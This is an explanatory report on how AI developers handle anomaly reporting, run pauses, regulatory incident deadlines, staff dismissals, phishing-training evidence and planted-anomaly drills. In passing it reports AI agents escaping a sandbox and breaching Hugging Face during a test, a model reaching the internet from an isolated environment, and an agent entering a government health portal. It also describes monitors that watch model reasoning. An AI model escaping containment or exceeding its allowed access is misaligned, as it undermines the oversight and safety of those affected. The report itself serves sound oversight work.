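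Suppose an operator notices at 02:10 that a model in a test has contacted an unfamiliar address. The operator halts the test and reports it by 02:15. The owner on duty acknowledges the report at 02:20 but cannot explain the connection. At 09:00 a colleague recognises the address as one they had allowed but not recorded. The company has lost nearly seven hours of testing over a harmless event. The procedure still worked, because it revealed an undocumented permission, and the owner should tell the operator this in their message.

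### Confidential reporting in aviation

American aviation has the best-known system for reporting mistakes without blame. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the pilots at TWA.

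The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, responded by starting a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over the reports in 1976. Its analysts read each one, sometimes phone the reporter for details, remove the names and warn the industry about hazards. The programme has received more than two million reports.

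The FAA will generally not fine pilots or suspend their licences for breaking a rule if they report the breach to NASA within ten days. The breach must have been unintentional and must not have involved a crime or an accident, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in breach during the previous five years. An AI developer could make a similar written promise to anyone who reports their own mistake within, say, a day.

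Even in aviation, the number of reports does not show how common a hazard is, because reporting is voluntary. Aviation reports also arrive after the flight has landed, whereas a training run may still be going wrong when the operator reports it. A developer therefore also needs a channel that somebody answers immediately.

Confidentiality is harder to protect at an AI developer than in aviation. Thousands of pilots fly the same routes, but perhaps six people know a particular training environment well enough to describe its faults, so removing a name will not hide who wrote the report. AI also has no outside body like NASA that understands the work, cannot punish anyone and is trusted by every company. Developers would hesitate to let staff send such a body details of unreleased models, which may be trade secrets.

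### OpenAI's new response rules

OpenAI published new rules in its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident. Software now monitors the reasoning and actions of OpenAI's models during training and tests, and the company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those paged may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

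The pause rule is the most valuable part because it requires a pause when staff are uncertain. Tracing an alert to a test, as the on-call staff did on 27 June, is no longer enough to let the test continue, because it does not show that the alert is false.

If staff meet both targets, at most an hour passes between detection and a pause. In July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first step to stop the tests. OpenAI has since replayed the records of the incident through its new monitors, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox.

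The replay used an incident that the company already knew in detail, so a real case from September is better evidence. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its leading models while it strengthened the isolation.

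The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. A smaller developer could begin by monitoring its riskiest runs.

In August, OpenAI was still planning to list the behaviours that staff must escalate, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, with a response for each level of severity. It was also working on a system to end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

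The company also promised to clarify who has the authority during an incident to pause or end the activity, isolate systems, order other containment measures, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. This matters because the pause rule involves three teams and does not specify who decides if they disagree. For example, a research team may find an explanation conclusive while the security team doubts it. The simplest solution is to let any one of the three teams pause the run and require all three to agree before it resumes.

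The 30-minute limits also apply to alerts from software. If an employee reports something odd, OpenAI has promised only that someone will assess the report and escalate it "appropriately". Employees made the first known sighting, in May, so their reports should have a time limit too.

### When a pause is worth its cost

A developer can work out how sure its staff need to be before they pause a run. Let *p* be the probability that continuing will cause harm, *H* the cost of that harm and *C* the cost of pausing. Assume for now that a pause would prevent the harm completely. Continuing then costs *pH* on average, and pausing costs *C* whether or not anything is wrong. Pausing is cheaper when

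pH > C, which is the same as p > C / H

Suppose a pause costs $50,000, the price of 10,000 processors for two hours at $2.50 an hour each. If the harm would cost $20 million, the threshold is 50,000 / 20,000,000 = 0.0025, or 0.25%. Staff should therefore pause if they think the chance of harm is above one in 400, even though they will nearly always find that nothing was wrong.

| Cost of pausing | Cost of harm | Pause if the probability of harm exceeds |
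|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $20 million | 0.025% |
| $50,000 | $20 million | 0.25% |
| $1 million | $20 million | 5% |
| $50,000 | $1 million | 5% |

The cost of harm has to include losses to outsiders. If half of the $20 million would fall on another company and the developer ignores that half, the threshold doubles to 0.5% and staff will continue some runs they should stop. Money already spent on the run should not count towards the cost of pausing, because a checkpoint preserves most of the work.

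A pause may also come too late to prevent all the harm. If it would prevent only half, the threshold again doubles to 0.5%. This favours pausing early over waiting for better evidence, since a pause usually prevents less harm the longer staff delay it.

The developer should do this calculation beforehand for each kind of anomaly and turn the result into a condition that people can observe, because nobody on a night shift can tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.5% chance. For example, the developer should write "pause if a test connects to an address that is not on its list" rather than "pause if the risk exceeds 0.25%".

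### False alarms

A threshold this low will produce many false alarms, each of which stops expensive work for nothing. On the figures above, the pauses are still worthwhile if one alert in 200 is real, because 200 pauses cost $10 million and prevent a loss of $20 million. If only one in 1,000 is real, preventing the same loss costs $50 million, so the threshold is too low.

Frequent alerts also use up time. If each false alarm pauses a run for 30 minutes, three a day would leave it idle for an hour and a half, and twenty would leave it idle for ten hours. A research team under pressure would soon look for a way to switch the alerts off.

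The formula leaves out the effect on people, which is more serious. False alarms probably tire people much as harmless approval requests do, so a rule that treats every anomaly as an emergency can make a real emergency easier to miss.

The best remedy is to make pauses less disruptive. Staff can often cut off one agent's network access, or suspend one kind of task, while the rest of the run continues. This lowers *C* and makes it sensible to act on weaker evidence. Automated checks can also examine an alert before it reaches staff, as OpenAI's system does.

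A developer should adjust a rule that keeps producing false alarms, but someone outside the team whose run it interrupts should approve the change. Otherwise the team can loosen the rule a little after each alarm until it never triggers one. No one should ever be penalised for raising a false alarm in good faith.

Large pauses are evidently possible. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, it had also paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after seeing unexpected failures, and restored limited access once it had added monitoring. Management probably had time to consider both decisions, however, so they are not evidence that a junior operator would feel free to stop a costly run at night.

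### Reporting incidents to governments

Developers must also report some incidents to a government, and the deadlines are short. Delaney and colleagues summarise the deadlines in California's SB 53 and in the EU's code of practice, a set of commitments developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident |
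|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

These duties cover fewer events than a developer's own list should. In California, tampering with a model's weights or losing control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls counts only if the deception clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which hurt nobody and began in a hacking test, might not qualify.

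It is also unclear whether the European duties apply to models that a company never releases. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the duties begin only when a company places a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the model that caused most of the damage. Delaney and colleagues think the rules arguably cover internal use, because the code counts a developer's own use of a model as "use" and requires protection against insider threats. However, the code binds only its signatories. There is less doubt in California and New York, where the laws explicitly require developers to plan for risks from internal use.

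The legal deadline for notifying the government of an incident generally runs from when the company learns of it, so a staff report that stays with one team can delay the notice by weeks. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to inform his government that an agent had entered a health statistics portal in June, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

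A developer can avoid most of these uncertainties by working to the shortest deadline that could apply and treating unreleased models as covered. The owner of a serious report should tell the legal team the same day and let them decide which authorities to notify.

### Legal protection for people who report

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law, and may not use a contract to stop them from doing so. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway.

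The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. It does not cover contractors, and it may not cover an ordinary engineer who happens to notice such an incident. It also does not list independent safety groups among those an employee may tell. California's general labour law protects more workers, but mainly when they report a breach of the law.

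The RAISE Act has no such section, so staff in New York depend on the state's general labour law. That law is wider in one respect, because it protects individual contractors and former employees as well as current staff. In Europe, developers that signed the code promise not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about serious risks from the developers' models. The EU's whistleblower directive separately protects people who report breaches of the AI Act.

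Few anomalies are serious enough for any of these laws to apply. Someone who reports a suspicious score or a missing firewall rule relies on the company's own promise, and will judge that promise by how the company treats colleagues who speak up.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's security staff asked three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, to unlock their personal phones. The company dismissed all three about a week later and publicly confirmed the dismissals on 1 October. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a *Wall Street Journal* report, says the company suspected them of leaking information about the design of its models to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. It also reports that Greenblatt denies leaking anything confidential to the press.

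OpenAI says the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. Some of them had set their messages to Greenblatt on Signal, a private messaging app, to delete automatically. A spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI's research leaders said they had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

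The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni reports having permission to talk to Greenblatt and removing company secrets from the proposal they discussed. Korbak was on the team that worked with METR on its Hugging Face review, which METR had hired Greenblatt to help with.

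Wang's case is the most relevant to honest error. She says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She also says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year before, and that she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. The spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves the reason for Wang's dismissal unclear.

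Neither side has published enough to settle the dispute. A developer has good reason to protect its designs, and self-deleting messages make it hard to establish what someone shared. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises the company but accepts that it may have legal or practical reasons for not explaining more. But if Wang's account is right, OpenAI left unwanted access in place for months and then dismissed the person who had asked for it to be removed.

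The researchers fear the effect will spread. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that their letter warned the company's statements had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Korbak told the *Journal* that colleagues now feared talking to outsiders and raising safety concerns. The three have an interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. OpenAI says critical debates about safety happen there every day. Even so, employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot be sure how to avoid doing it themselves.

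*OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter of 29 October in which twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three dismissed staff had shared, why that justified firing them, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising concerns.

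The researchers' letter asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help regardless of who is right about the dismissals. Anthropic has done something similar by telling its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. A developer should also name an approved channel that records messages, since the records can clear an innocent employee as well as expose a leak. Before dismissing anyone who has recently raised a safety concern, it could ask a board member outside the management team to review the evidence and give the employee the reasons in writing.

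## Training staff and testing whether they report

Rules for reporting anomalies and stopping runs depend on operators noticing anomalies and acting on them, often alone and at night. Most organisations prepare their staff with a yearly security course. In the best trials of such training, which dealt with fraudulent emails, it barely changed what people did. In one of these trials, however, ordinary employees were good at detecting attacks once they had a button for reporting them.

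### What operators have to be able to do

Operators need to know which permissions they hold, what an anomaly looks like, how to check a script, how to refuse a request and how to report. They can learn the facts from a page of notes, and a quiz can test their recall. Acting on those facts during a busy shift takes practice, and a developer can only find out whether staff can do it by watching them try.

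| Skill | What a quiz can check | What practice can check |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing one's permissions | The operator can name the access levels | The operator lists what their account can copy or delete, then compares the list with the system's record |
| Recognising an anomaly | The operator can give an example | The operator finds the one fault in a set of mostly normal run records |
| Checking a script | The operator knows the steps | The operator writes down what a script will change and notices a deletion buried in it |
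| Refusing a request | The operator knows which actions need a second person | The operator turns down a senior colleague who wants to skip the approval |
| Reporting | The operator knows the channel | The operator reports a doubtful anomaly within the time limit |

The permissions exercise is useful even for experienced staff. An operator who discovers a permission they didn't know they had probably doesn't need it, and the security team can remove it the same day.

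Refusing a colleague is probably the hardest of these skills, because the operator may depend on that colleague for their next project. A standard reply such as "I'll run it as soon as the folder's owner approves" makes it easier, because it turns down the shortcut without accusing anyone. Senior staff should practise too, by asking for something improper and thanking the person who refuses. When an agent asks for wider access after hitting an error, the operator can ask which file or system the task needs and grant access only to that.

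### Phishing training at a hospital system

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a page of advice to anyone who clicks, a method called embedded training. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this method at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system.

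The trial covered 19,789 employees, who each received one imitation email a month for eight months in 2023. The hospital system randomly assigned them to five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, employees who clicked saw a training page, and each group had a different version. The page was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or about the email that had just fooled them. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an ordinary error page.

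Training reduced the share of people who clicked by 1.7 percentage points on average. The choice of email had a much larger effect. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, compared with 30.8% for one about holiday policy. By the eighth month, 56% of staff had clicked at least once.

Staff also had to take a yearly security course. Their deadlines fell on different dates, so the researchers could check whether people who had taken it recently did better. They found no significant link. The trial had no group exempt from the course, so it could have missed a lasting benefit that all staff shared. But earlier studies found that people's scores on security quizzes improve after a course and fall back within about five months. If that knowledge had affected what people clicked on, those who had taken the course recently should have done better.

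The results were probably weak partly because few people read the training pages. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. People who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one and did not finish. The exercise may work, or careful people may be more likely to finish it. Ho and colleagues lean slightly towards the first explanation, because finishing a plain text page brought no such benefit.

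Laboratory studies of training have found much better results, but their volunteers often spent several minutes on the material, and in one case 15 minutes. So people may well learn from training when they give it their attention, but making it compulsory does not guarantee that they will. In an earlier study, hospital staff who had failed at least five tests had to take a course, and they went on failing more often than their colleagues.

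### What employees' reports caught

In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months. Half of them saw a voluntary training page if they fell for a simulated phishing email. That half later took 2,730 dangerous actions, such as entering a password, compared with 2,155 in the untrained half. A false sense of security may explain the difference. Among those who remembered the page and answered a questionnaire, 43% said it had made them feel safe.

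A short warning at the top of a suspicious email worked much better. Employees who saw no warning took 2,994 dangerous actions, and those who saw a short one took 998. Adding the reasons for the warning made no significant difference.

The company also gave staff a button for reporting suspicious emails. People who used computers for varied work reported 22% of the imitations they received, while those who mostly used one specialised program reported 7.6%. About a tenth of all reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30–40% within half an hour. Reporting did not decline over the 15 months, and people who received confirmation that they had reported a bad email later reported more.

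In the last five months, employees also sent in 918 reports of real phishing emails, which revealed 252 large campaigns. Only 68% of reports were accurate, but software sorted them first, so IT staff had to judge only about 1.5 emails a day, even though more than 21,000 people had the button.

People were much worse at reporting their own mistakes. Of the untrained employees who took a dangerous action, only 6% reported the email straight away. Most of the others presumably did not realise they had been fooled.

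### What carries over to AI developers

Neither trial involved an AI developer. Unlike a phishing email, an anomaly in a training run is not usually designed to deceive, and operators know far more about their runs than nurses know about email security. Better training might therefore help operators more than it helped hospital staff, but these trials can't show by how much.

Attention probably matters for operators too. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024), a later study with a partner company, found that people fell for phishing more through inattention than through lack of knowledge. An operator who knows the rules well can still become inattentive on a long shift. The success of the short warning also suggests changing the tool before trying to change the operator. For example, a launch screen could warn the operator if a script requests access to a folder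 that its written statement does not mention. These warnings must be rare, or operators will click past them as they do with routine approval prompts.

Reporting may transfer less well, because the company in the trial had thousands of potential witnesses. If 100 employees received the same phishing email, Lain and colleagues would expect 8 to 25 of them to report it, one of them probably within five minutes. Perhaps three operators watch a training run. If each independently had a 22% chance of reporting an anomaly, the chance that at least one did so would be

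1 − (1 − 0.22)³ ≈ 0.53

To raise this to 95%, each operator would need a 63% chance of reporting. The true chance that someone reports could be lower than the formula gives, because people who see their colleagues do nothing tend to do nothing themselves. A small team therefore cannot rely on having several members and has to make sure that each one reports.

### CISA's 2026 guide

On 9 September 2026 CISA published a new edition of its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide*, which first appeared in 2020. The guide is for any organisation, not specifically for AI developers. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2026), CISA expects a good programme to identify the organisation's most valuable assets, assess the risk that individual insiders pose, and cover potential victims and vulnerable areas. The programme should also help people who may be moving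 towards harmful behaviour before an incident occurs, and control and track access to limit both deliberate and accidental harm.

CISA also recommends a group with members from physical security, human resources, IT, legal and privacy teams, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). Such a group can connect facts that look harmless on their own. At an AI developer, it should also include someone from research, since a lawyer is unlikely to know whether an agent's behaviour is normal for a given run.

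Press accounts differ on how far the guide covers AI. Security Today says it includes warnings that insiders with privileged access could poison training data, alter a model's parameters or expose sensitive information through unapproved AI tools, as well as advice to train employees in using AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* says the new AI material covers only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people. The article attributes this description to CISA, so the description may reflect the agency's announcement more than the guide's full text. Deception is relevant to training either way. An operator who receives an unusual request from an executive by voice or video should call back on a known number, because the caller may be a deepfake.

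SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) points out that CISA's guide doesn't cover the risks from AI agents and automated accounts inside an organisation. A developer could follow all of CISA's advice and still have operators who don't know what their agents can access.

### Courses, drills, planted anomalies and rehearsed shutdowns

A yearly course is cheap, reaches everyone and gives new staff a way to learn the rules. But a completion record shows only that someone reached the end of the course. Mika Aalto, who runs the security training company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that punitive yearly courses had failed to change behaviour. He sells an alternative, but the hospital trial gives his claim some support. A developer can keep the course short and repeat it when the rules change, without treating completion as evidence that staff will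 report.

In a drill, team members work through an incident they know is invented. The organiser might show records of an agent connecting to an unfamiliar network address and ask each person to write down whom they would tell and who is allowed to stop the run. If the answers differ, the team has found a gap that a course would not have revealed. A drill cannot show whether people would have noticed the address themselves, because they are already expecting a problem.

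Planted anomalies test whether staff report problems they come across in ordinary work. A small group introduces a fault without announcing when. For instance, a test tries to contact an address that the developer owns but has left off the test's list of permitted addresses, or a request for approval includes a script that would delete a folder of dummy files. The group records each fault, makes sure it can do no harm if nobody notices, and removes it after a set time. It should never plant a faulty reward in a main training run, because the model would learn from it.

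Frequent planted faults may also keep people alert to rare problems, but they could increase false alarms, as bursts of frequent targets did in the laboratory. The reporting channel therefore needs enough staff to handle them. Anyone who reports a fault should be thanked promptly. Someone who misses one can be told later, in private, because *Content, Nudges and Incentives* found that training at a quieter time worked as well as training on the spot. It also found no benefit from rewards.

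Planted faults can harm the staff they are meant to test. Studies that Ho and colleagues cite found that simulated phishing can cause stress and make staff less confident in their own abilities. UC San Diego Health assured its employees that their results would not affect their jobs, and an AI developer should promise the same in writing. It should also tell staff that such tests take place, because people who discover secret tests may stop trusting the reporting channel.

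A more serious danger is that an operator mistakes a real anomaly for a test. To prevent this, staff should treat every anomaly as real until the person handling the report has checked the list of planted faults. Because this check takes a minute and can happen before anyone pauses an expensive run, planted faults are a better test of whether staff report anomalies than of whether they would stop a run.

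Developers can separately test whether staff can stop a run by rehearsing a shutdown on a small one. A junior operator halts the run while its usual owner is away, and a second person checks that every process has ended and that the saved checkpoint loads. The second person is needed because staff can overlook something still running, as OpenAI's staff did with one checkpoint in July 2026. Some rehearsals should take place at night, when the people who know the system best are asleep.

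### What to measure

The share of planted anomalies that staff report is the most direct measure, but it depends heavily on how obvious the anomalies are. In the hospital trial, a manager who sent the holiday email in January and the password email in February would have seen failures fall from about 31% to 2% even if staff had not improved. A developer can avoid this problem by preparing a fixed set of faults of varying difficulty and assigning them to teams at random, so that differences in difficulty don't bias the comparison.

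A manager should look at the slowest tenth of reporting times as well as the average, because slow cases are hard to see in the average. The developer should count anomalies that nobody reported as failures to meet the time limit. Otherwise, a team that reports one fault in two minutes and misses nine others will look excellent.

Time to stop should be measured from the decision to halt until the last process ends, not until someone types the command. If a rehearsal takes much longer than the previous one, the system has probably changed without the operators knowing.

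Counting the people at each access level takes an accurate list, not an experiment. Delaney and colleagues would include people who can access the weights of retired but still capable models, and would separately count those who can use versions with weaker safety filters. A rise in either count is not necessarily bad, but someone should be able to explain it.

Developers also need to count exceptions to the rules and record who approved each one and when it ends. Three exceptions that are two years old are a bigger problem than ten that expire this week. The risks apply to senior people too. SecureWorld reports that CISA's acting director uploaded sensitive contracting documents to a public version of ChatGPT under a temporary exception.

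Nobody's bonus should depend on any of these figures, because that would give managers a reason to warn their teams before a test to raise the share reported, or to leave exceptions unrecorded to keep their number low.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose staff report all 30 of the anomalies a developer plants in a year. The true miss rate could still be close to 10%. If staff miss a share *p* of anomalies, the chance that they report all of *n* planted ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

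p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For *n* = 30 this gives 9.5%. A team that misses anomalies at that rate would still get a perfect result by luck in about one such year in twenty.

| Planted anomalies, all reported | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If staff miss none of the tests, the highest plausible miss rate is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 tests, or nearly six a week for a year, which may be feasible across a large company but not for one team. If staff miss one of 30 tests, the highest plausible rate rises from about 10% to about 15%.

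The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real anomalies. Thirty tests reveal little about the night shift if they all take place on the day shift, or about subtle faults if they all use obvious ones. A developer that can run only 30 tests should therefore spread them across teams, hours and types of fault, and concentrate on the anomalies that would do the most harm.

Small numbers also make it hard to tell whether a new course has helped. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 2,095 people in each group to reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. A developer with a few dozen tests a year can't measure an improvement of that size, but it can learn a lot from each failure by asking why the operator did not report the fault and fixing the cause.

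### Risk reports on internal use

Regulators also want evidence about insiders. Delaney and colleagues suggest organising it by means, motive and opportunity, as a detective might.

| Factor | What the developer has to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Internal models give insiders little dangerous help beyond what public models offer | Comparisons with public models on biological, chemical and hacking tasks; whether the model refuses harmful requests from staff |
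| Motive | Few insiders are likely to want to cause harm | Background checks for high-risk roles; breaches of security rules, malicious or not; the number of people flagged as a concern |
| Opportunity | An insider could not easily cause harm undetected | Numbers at each access level; logs and alerts; approvals by more than one person; security tests in which an insider works with a foreign intelligence service |

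Evidence about means tends to go out of date first, because models keep improving. Motive is hard to rule out, since even excellent vetting may miss a foreign agent. Evidence about opportunity is strongest when the developer regularly tests its own controls by attacking them.

The framework of means, motive and opportunity needs adjusting for mistakes. An honest operator has no motive, and the means may be a single wrong setting, so only opportunity and how fast someone notices matter. Delaney and colleagues propose that developers report whether employees receive training to recognise phishing and coercion. Given the trial results at the hospital and the company, such training is weak evidence of safety. A regulator would learn much more from the results of planted anomalies and rehearsed shutdowns.

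California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report on the risks of internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule". The option of "another reasonable schedule" gives developers considerable freedom over when they report. The European code of practice asks signatories to describe how they use a model, including to develop other models, and which security measures protect it.

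Delaney and colleagues recommend more than the legal minimum. A developer would write a safety case, a structured argument that using the model internally is acceptably safe, and include the strongest objections to that argument. If a new model or a serious incident undermined the argument, the developer would send an update within 14 days. The quarterly report would then serve mainly to catch small changes that add up. For example, one new tool may not justify an update, but ten could give an agent far more access than it had a few months earlier.

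### Confidentiality and the case for disclosure

Delaney and colleagues want the details about insiders to go to regulators in a separate, confidential annex. A description of who gets access, what the monitoring looks for and how the company vets people could serve as instructions for a dishonest employee. For the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of tests in which hired hackers attack their systems. Privacy and employment law may also limit what a company can reveal about staff it has flagged, especially if it has flagged only two or three.

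However, if only a regulator sees the evidence, the public has to trust that the regulator can assess it, and in California a single adviser reviews the reports. Outside researchers cannot point out weak arguments, and customers and engineers deciding where to work cannot compare a developer with its rivals. A developer may also put less effort into its figures if it expects only the regulator to see them. Delaney and colleagues themselves write that transparency about current defences is more valuable because defending against sophisticated insiders is so difficult.

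A developer can publish results without revealing its methods. It could disclose how many people can copy the weights, how many anomalies it planted and what share staff reported, how long its last rehearsed shutdown took, and how many exceptions are more than 90 days old. These figures would not help a thief avoid the alarms, because the rules that trigger alerts, the location of planted faults and the names of people with access would stay in the annex.

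A poor result is harder to publish, because an insider who learns that staff miss a third of planted anomalies may be encouraged to misuse their access. The developer could give the regulator the figure at once and publish it after a fixed delay, such as six months, whether or not staff have improved since. Without a fixed date, companies would be tempted to publish only the results from good years.
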